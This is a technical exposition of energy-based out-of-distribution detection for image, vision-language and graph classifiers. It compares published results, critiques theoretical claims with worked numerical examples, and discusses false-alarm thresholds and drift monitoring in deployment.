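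Free energy and minimum energy differ by at most 2.3 for ten classes, and by very little when one logit dominates, so the two scores can be almost interchangeable. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 48.24% for free energy and 48.23% for max logit.

### Why cross-entropy is not energy-only training

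Most classifiers train with cross-entropy. In terms of energy, at T = 1, this loss is

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − F(x).

Training on energy alone would keep only the first term. The second term raises the energies of all the labels for that image, especially those with high probability. Cross-entropy is therefore contrastive, but only among the labels for one image, and it never compares one image with another.

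If we add any number c(x) to all the logits of an image, both terms fall by c(x) and the loss doesn't change. Two classifiers can therefore have identical predictions and losses but rank images by energy in opposite orders. The 2020 paper describes its score as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". That would require the density to be proportional to exp(−F(x)), but cross-entropy doesn't enforce this.

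The level of the logits depends instead on the details of training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits sums to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's class weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that average towards zero. After long training, the logits of any image should then average roughly zero, so (8, 1, 0) would become (5, −2, −3). The energy of such a classifier mostly reflects how far the highest logit is above the others.

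In the 2020 paper, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.91 at telling CIFAR-10 images, the familiar data, from images of house numbers. The likelihood from a joint energy-based model, a classifier that also learns a density for its inputs, had an AUROC of 0.67.

But this score has its own version of the learned-direction failure. If we ignore biases, doubling the length of an image's feature vector (the input to the last layer) doubles its logits. For example, the logits (5, −2, −3) become (10, −4, −6), and the energy falls from about −5 to −10. An unfamiliar image with an unusually long feature vector can therefore score as more familiar than the training data.

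### From the 2020 result to current benchmarks

In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, using energy instead of softmax lowered the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell on the house-number and texture datasets. Later evaluations did not reproduce the large improvement in FPR95. The table includes ImageNet results from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The unfamiliar datasets differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

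| Source | Familiar data and network | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |
| | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.41 | 73.60 | 75.53 | 79.56 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 37.21 | 48.24 | 89.83 | 90.00 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.40 | 56.26 | 78.60 | 80.15 |
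| *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 49.06 | 50.46 | 84.62 | 84.03 |

On CIFAR-10, energy's FPR95 was 18 points lower than softmax's in the first study and 11 points higher in the second, though their AUROCs hardly differed in either. Wu and colleagues also scored each image by its distance to nearby training images in the feature space of the same ResNet-18, which gave an FPR95 of 27.52%, well below both energy and softmax.

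Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 66.5% for softmax and over 60% for energy, max logit and entropy.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 22 scores on networks trained on four small-image datasets. In a convolutional network, energy and max logit were most consistently among the best scores for unfamiliar images close to the training data. For more distant images, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mainly reconstruction and residual scores. Some of these are the minimum energy of a linear model applied to the classifier's features, so on those networks a minimum energy in the original sense often did better than the energy computed from logits.

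The energy score is still a standard baseline. *CORE* (2026) calls logit-based scores the most consistent across architectures in its benchmarks. *TriScore* (October 2026) compared its method with 15 existing ones, including energy and max logit, on four ImageNet classifiers.

### Fine-tuning with outliers

The 2020 paper also proposed fine-tuning the classifier to separate the energies of familiar images from those of outliers, which are unlabelled images from elsewhere. It adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

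- (E(x) − m_in)² for a familiar image whose energy is above m_in
- (m_out − E(x))² for an outlier whose energy is below m_out

Here E(x) is the free energy. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. With these margins, the familiar image with energy −11.19 would get a penalty of about 139, and an outlier with energy −7.11 would get about 4.5. The team also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, but the energies themselves then drifted.

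Ten passes of fine-tuning, with a large collection of web images as outliers, cut the average FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. This differs from detecting unfamiliar images after training on familiar data alone, because the fine-tuned model has seen a broad sample of what it should reject. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests the plain and fine-tuned versions on plant diseases.

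Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what the margins teach the model. Suppose that, among training images identical to x, a share p are familiar and the rest are outliers. Between the margins, the expected penalty is

p(E − m_in)² + (1 − p)(m_out − E)²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

E = p·m_in + (1 − p)·m_out.

With the CIFAR-10 margins, the ideal energy is −23 for an image that is certainly familiar, −14 for one that is equally likely to be familiar or an outlier, and −5 for one that is certainly an outlier. Cross-entropy doesn't change these values, because adding the same number to every logit can produce any energy without changing the class probabilities. The ideal energy therefore ranks images exactly as a discriminator between the two training datasets would.

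The result applies to a model with unlimited data and capacity, but the experiments agree with it fairly well. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages photos as outliers. Energy fine-tuning had a mean FPR95 of 18.59% over seven other test sets, compared with 19.56% for an explicit discriminator that shared its features with a classifier.

What the model learns depends heavily on the outliers used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned energy score accepted 1.44% of held-out OpenImages photographs as in-distribution, but 65.60% of the similar-looking photographs in CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence from an ordinary classifier accepted 60.43% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, so fine-tuning didn't help with the hardest case.

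The same analysis applies to likelihoods. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a true density ranks images in the same order as an ideal discriminator between the data and uniform noise. Telling the two apart can require little knowledge of image content, as with noise-contrastive estimation, which is another reason likelihoods can be poor OOD scores.

Wu and colleagues object that the margins don't account for changes in the partition function Z during fine-tuning. Their replacement loss uses only the difference between two energies, so log Z cancels. Their objection matters if the aim is to estimate a density, which isn't necessary for a discriminator.

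They also replaced outside images with rotated, blurred and otherwise altered training images. On CIFAR-10, the new loss barely changed the average FPR95, from 15.61% with the margins to 15.33%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the average from 49.78% to 39.25%. But with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the CIFAR-100 model's FPR95 was 69.94%, higher than the 59.21% for the energy score without fine-tuning.

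### What the last layer discards

A classifier's last layer usually has more input features than classes, so some changes to the features don't affect the logits. Suppose there are three features and two classes, and the logits are the first two features. The feature vectors (4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 100) then have the same logits, and so the same energy, however unusual a third feature of 100 may be. The directions that leave every logit unchanged form the null space of the last layer. With 128 features and ten classes, the null space has at least 118 dimensions.

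Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, describe this weakness and a milder one. Outside the null space, a feature change of length d can change the logits by as little as d times the last layer's smallest nonzero singular value. If that value is 0.01, a change of length 100 may move the logits by only 1. They propose an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features before the last layer, and a penalty that increases the smallest singular value.

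They applied these remedies to classifiers that already train with synthetic outliers. The best settings lowered average FPR95 from 33.66% to 28.22% on CIFAR-10, from 50.96% to 42.77% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.33% to 36.50% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Other settings made detection worse. Reducing the features to ten raised FPR95 to 37.61% on CIFAR-10, and using the singular-value penalty without the extra layer raised it to about 65% on the ImageNet subset.

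The gains are more convincing than the explanation for them. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the map from the original 128 features to ten logits still has a null space of at least 118 dimensions. The extra layer only discards those directions earlier. The improvement may instead come from training, since the CIFAR-10 baseline generates its outliers in feature space, and this is easier with fewer dimensions.

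A larger singular value also guarantees a change in the logits, but not in the energy. For example, the logits (8, 1, 0) and (1, 8, 0) are far apart but have the same energy. *CORE* instead splits the features into a part that carries the classifier's confidence and an orthogonal part, which it treats as evidence of whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

### A minimum energy over two classes

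The 2026 collider study by Ramos and colleagues, whose threshold served as an example earlier, uses the minimum over labels directly. A network maps each particle collision to a point f(x), each class has a reference point e_y, and the energy is the squared distance between them:

E(x, y) = ||f(x) − e_y||².

The score is the squared distance to the nearer reference point. Unlike the negative of the largest logit, it can't fall below zero, and it grows as f(x) moves away from both points.

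Training still uses cross-entropy over the two classes, which doesn't fully constrain the energies. In the main experiment, the reference points are (−1, −1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). A collision mapped to the second point has zero energy. If the network maps it to (4, −2, 1, 1), both class energies rise by 18, but the class probabilities and the loss stay the same. Training therefore doesn't require familiar collisions to have low energy.

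The score worked on synthetic data with 20 features, where the study reports an AUROC of 0.993 in its results table and 1 in the text. The test was easy because, in half the features, the noise had 40 times the standard deviation of the familiar data. On simulated Higgs boson decays, Ramos and colleagues adjusted the temperature used to convert energies into class probabilities, to make estimates of the signal's strength less sensitive to detector errors. They didn't test the threshold on these data.

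## Does a model that detects shift also cope with it?

A model detects a shift if its energy rises on the shifted inputs, and copes with the shift if its predictions stay accurate. The minimum energy is only a score, so the predictions usually come from a classifier, which may share features with the energy model or be a separate network. The energy can rise or not, and the predictions can stay accurate or not, in any combination.

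| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low energy | An ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | A handwritten 9, labelled "4" by a model that never trained on 9s |
| High energy | A mirrored photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | A photograph of a dog under heavy noise, labelled "frog" |

The mirrored dog gets a high energy only if the training photographs have a preferred direction, for example because most of the dogs face left. The classifier can still be right, because direction doesn't help to identify a dog. The model can build the 9 from the strokes of other digits, so the 9 gets a low energy, but every label the classifier can give it is wrong.

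In their critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues gave an example similar to the 9, using photographs. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped so much with the cats' that a score based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of only 0.537.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that rejecting flagged inputs will improve accuracy on the rest. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 shifted images correctly and an energy threshold flags 800 of the 1,000. If errors are equally common among flagged and unflagged images, rejecting the flagged ones discards 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and accuracy on the remaining 200 is still 90%.

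### Why invariance hides a shift

Suppose a change T leaves a network's features φ the same, so that φ(Tx) = φ(x) for every image x. The network's predictions are then as accurate after the change as before. But any score computed from φ is also unchanged, so its AUROC for detecting the change is exactly 0.5.

Li and colleagues point out that researchers choose architectures and data augmentation to make predictions invariant to changes of appearance. Using those predictions to detect such changes therefore works against the classifier's design.

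The conflict depends on both tasks using the same features. In the two-pixel data, swapping the pixels doesn't affect a classifier that uses only their sum, but it raises the average energy of a separate model with energy x_R² from 0.25 to 4. Together, the two models detect the swap and cope with it.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found a related conflict between the layers of one network. Layers that clustered images of the same class more tightly tended to give better detection by classifier energy (a correlation of 0.77) but worse generalisation (−0.60). Generalisation here means how well a new classifier, trained on the features, can sort images of new classes, which is different from staying accurate on noisy images of old ones. Their remedy keeps features varied in the main network and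 adds a later layer that clusters them tightly for detection.

### What training on outliers costs

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured the conflict between detecting shift and coping with it in classifiers fine-tuned to give outliers high energy. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut FPR95 from 32.45% to 3.61%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (96.11% to 96.10%), but accuracy on images with added noise fell from 87.35% to 79.03%.

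They also varied the weight of the energy penalty.

| Weight of the penalty | FPR95 | Error on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.57% | 9.55% |
| 0.0001 | 14.69% | 9.46% |
| 0.001 | 13.54% | 10.32% |
| 0.01 | 8.15% | 16.43% |
| 0.1 | 6.11% | 24.38% |

The smallest penalty weight improved detection without reducing accuracy, and accuracy fell substantially only at higher weights. The starting values differ from those in the main comparison, although the paper describes the settings as the same, so the numbers can only be compared within the table.

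For detectors based on softmax confidence, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the classifier's loss on noisy images. The bound rises as predictions on new classes become more uncertain. It also depends on how differently the network can treat noisy images and new classes, and if that difference is large, the bound is too low to be useful.

Their argument for energy is less formal. Gradient descent on the penalty lowers an outlier's largest logit the most, which they expect to make its prediction uncertain. But an outlier can reach the target energy while its prediction stays confident. With a target of −5, lowering the logits from (8, 1, 0) to (5, 1, 0) is enough, and the softmax confidence only falls from 0.999 to 0.98.

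Their own remedy also suggests the conflict is avoidable. They added a second penalty that keeps the class probabilities of outliers as they were before fine-tuning. With it, energy fine-tuning reached 87.45% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 6.17%, though accuracy on clean images fell to 95.19%.

The full method treats the network's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities. The parameters (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the second distribution is far more spread out. The method uses this spread to detect outliers and the average to classify. It had an FPR95 of 5.89% and an accuracy of 88.01% on noisy images. Like energy fine-tuning, it needs outliers for training.

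### Restoring an input by lowering its energy

An energy model might also help a classifier cope with a shift. Computing the usual score adjusts the latent variable and keeps the input fixed. If gradient descent changes the input instead, it can move a corrupted image back towards the data.

Suppose noise turns the two-pixel image (2, 0.3) into (3, 2.3). Descent on the energy x_R² moves it to (3, 0), which cuts the squared error from 5 to 1.09. The noise in the left pixel remains, because the energy is the same for any value there. Descent also erases the 0.3 that belonged to the original image.

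The same trade-off applies to the earlier linear model with 784 pixels and 50 latent directions. Full descent removes about 94% of independent pixel noise, but also the 10% of the images' variance that lies outside the latent directions. On average, full descent brings an image closer to its clean version only if the noise variance is more than about 11% of the average pixel variance.

Descent also changes unfamiliar images. It turns the image (0, 50) into (0, 0), which has zero energy, so a system that restores its inputs should score them before restoring them.

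The 2019 paper by Du and Mordatch made an early case that energy models are robust as well as good at detection. Their models used contrastive training, not energy-only training. Du and Mordatch ran noisy descent on the energy, starting from CIFAR-10 test images with masked areas or scattered black and white pixels, and recovered plausible images. But the object turned into a different one in about 30% of cases, and in about 10% of cases even when descent started from the clean original. A restored image can therefore look normal and still lead to the wrong label.

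Du and Mordatch also tested adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong label. Their model had a separate energy for each class. It ran ten steps of noisy descent from the attacked image, then picked the class with the lowest energy. Against large attacks it was more accurate than a classifier trained to resist them, but its accuracy without any attack was only 49.6%. The noisy descent may have made successful attacks harder to find without making them impossible. Du and Mordatch did try attacks that took the descent into account, and these worked less well than simpler ones.

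The energy model's detection results were also weaker than its average suggests. Its mean AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets was 0.62, compared with 0.47 for PixelCNN++ and 0.42 for Glow, but one of the five was random noise, which all three models detected perfectly. Without it, the energy model's mean is 0.53.

Later work gave mixed results. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) reports better detection than the earlier unsupervised models it compares, and suggests that better sampling during training removed low-energy regions far from the data. As described earlier, Yoon and colleagues found that a model like Du and Mordatch's detected house numbers worse than chance. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) reports that joint energy-based models became more robust when also trained on attacked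 images, so energy training alone had not made them as robust as they could be.

### Change in energy in vision-language models

More recent work tries to improve detection and accuracy together. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, use CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". If s_j is the cosine similarity to the caption for class j, the energy is

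E₀ = −log Σ exp(s_j/τ), with τ = 0.01.

The method sets the highest similarity to zero and recomputes the energy. The increase, called ΔEnergy, should be large for a familiar image, because one caption fits it much better than the rest.

For example, an image with caption similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 has an energy of −25.0 and a ΔEnergy of 5.0. Another with similarities of 0.27, 0.265 and 0.20 has an energy of −27.5 and a ΔEnergy of 0.97. The second image is more familiar by plain energy, although two captions fit it almost equally well, while the first is more familiar by ΔEnergy.

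Zhu and colleagues prove that ΔEnergy is higher for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one, assuming that the familiar image has the higher top similarity and that the remaining similarities contribute about the same total for both images. Plain energy also ranks the two images correctly under these assumptions, so this part of the theorem doesn't explain the advantage of ΔEnergy.

The theorem also shows that ΔEnergy leaves a larger gap between the two images than MCM, the softmax confidence p computed from the same similarities. A larger gap need not mean better detection. When the other similarities are well above zero, as in the example, ΔEnergy is almost exactly −log(1 − p). This widens the gaps between scores but doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Any gain in detection over MCM must come mainly from the version used in the experiments, which changes each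 of the two highest similarities in turn and averages the results.

Another theorem guarantees fewer false acceptances than MCM produces, but only for images whose top similarity is at most τ ln 2, or about 0.007. The vector of such an image is nearly at right angles to every caption's vector.

The main test treated 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as unfamiliar. The table shows AUROCs for separating the two, first with ordinary photographs of the known classes and then with altered versions such as sketches.

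| Score | Known classes, ordinary photographs | Known classes, changed appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 0.769 | 0.672 |
| MCM | 0.858 | 0.757 |
| Softmax confidence, adapted to CLIP | 0.856 | 0.786 |
| ΔEnergy | 0.871 | 0.787 |

ΔEnergy is much better than plain energy but only slightly better than the best softmax score, and the difference almost vanishes when the known classes change appearance.

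Zhu and colleagues also fine-tune CLIP's captions with 16 images per class. They mask the image vector, keeping only the 40% to 60% of entries that best match the top caption, and their loss lowers the energy of the masked vector. They prove that this can raise a lower bound on ΔEnergy. They also prove that it makes the curvature of the classification loss similar for masked and unmasked images, which they take as a sign of good generalisation. The second proof assumes that masking changes the image vector only a little, which is doubtful when it removes about half the entries.

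The fine-tuned model was 63.28% accurate on images of known classes whose appearance had changed, against 62.83% for the next best method. It separated these images from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.764 for the best competitor. The tradeoff was an accuracy of 81.52% on ordinary photographs, three points below the best method.

The conflict also appears on a second benchmark, but one method avoids it. CRoFT, a competing method, raised accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, from 96.1% to 97.3%. But its FPR95, averaged over PACS and a second collection, was 56.5%, about twice that of CLIP without fine-tuning. The method of Zhu and colleagues reached 97.2% on PACS with an average FPR95 of 21.0%.

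### Energy and robustness in graph networks

Graph neural networks classify objects made of connected parts, such as molecules. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, connect a classifier's energy to its local robust radius, which is how far an input can move in any direction without changing the predicted class. They approximate this radius by dividing the gap between the two highest logits by how steeply that gap changes with the input.

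According to their theorem, energy falls as the radius grows. With two classes and logits γ/2 and −γ/2, the energy is −log(2 cosh(γ/2)), which falls as the gap γ widens. For more classes, the proof holds the top logit fixed, and then the relation can reverse. Of the earlier examples, (3, −4, −5) has a wider gap than (3, 3, 3) but also higher energy. So energy doesn't always fall as the radius grows, even before accounting for differences in steepness.

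The training method doesn't depend on the theorem being true. A generator produces features like those of the training graphs, and gradient ascent raises their energy to imitate a shift. The classifier then learns to give these altered features their original labels. A second term in the loss lowers their energy back to the level of familiar data.

On synthetic graphs whose size differs between training and test data, accuracy rose from 53.46% to 77.96% under shift and from 90.73% to 91.23% on familiar graphs. Removing the energy term lowered accuracy under shift to 41.63%. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, the classifier's AUROC under shift rose from 69.55 to 73.31 (out of 100).

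Before this training, energy rose with graph size, which made the shift detectable. The energy term trains the classifier to remove that difference in energy. If this works on real shifted graphs, the classifier copes better with the shift, but its energy becomes a worse detector. The experiments measured only classification, so it is unknown how much detection worsens.

Both lines of work use energies computed from a classifier's logits or from similarities between images and captions. Neither tested a model trained on energy alone, so the gains may not carry over to minimum energy.

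### What to do with a high score

A deployed system can refuse to answer when the energy is high, or send the input to a person. Which inputs it should treat this way depends on the task. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the aim of detection as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that these include some inputs whose appearance has changed, since such changes range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. For example, the system may still be right to answer when a photograph is slightly blurred, but not when a thumb covers the object.

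False alarms limit how often a system can send inputs for review. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs flags the other 5%, or 500 out of 10,000. If each review takes two minutes, checking these false alarms takes almost 17 hours. A threshold that accepts 99% would cut the false alarms to 100 but let more unfamiliar inputs through.

The actual number of false alarms also depends on how accurately the threshold was estimated. With 1,000 validation images, the true false-alarm rate could easily be between 3.6% and 6.4%, or 360 to 640 alarms.

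A prediction can be unsafe even when energy is low, so a system should also check the classifier's confidence, which can reveal different problems. For example, a photograph that contains both a dog and a cat can be entirely familiar and still have no single right label. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with several valid labels had much higher uncertainty than other familiar images.

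Tracking the mean energy over time can reveal gradual drift, because averaging makes small shifts easier to detect. With 10,000 independent inputs a day, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off even for harmless differences between weekdays and weekends. Limits based on how much the daily mean has varied in the past are better. The share of flagged inputs is also worth tracking, since a rise from 5% to 8% means 300 extra flags a day.

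Neither number shows whether accuracy has changed. The mean energy may rise when a new camera mirrors its images, even if the predictions stay right. It may also stay flat while accuracy falls, for example when a new class made of familiar parts becomes common. To detect that fall, someone has to label a random sample of all inputs, including those with low energy. With 200 labelled inputs and a true accuracy of 95%, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the sample can reveal a large drop but not a small one.
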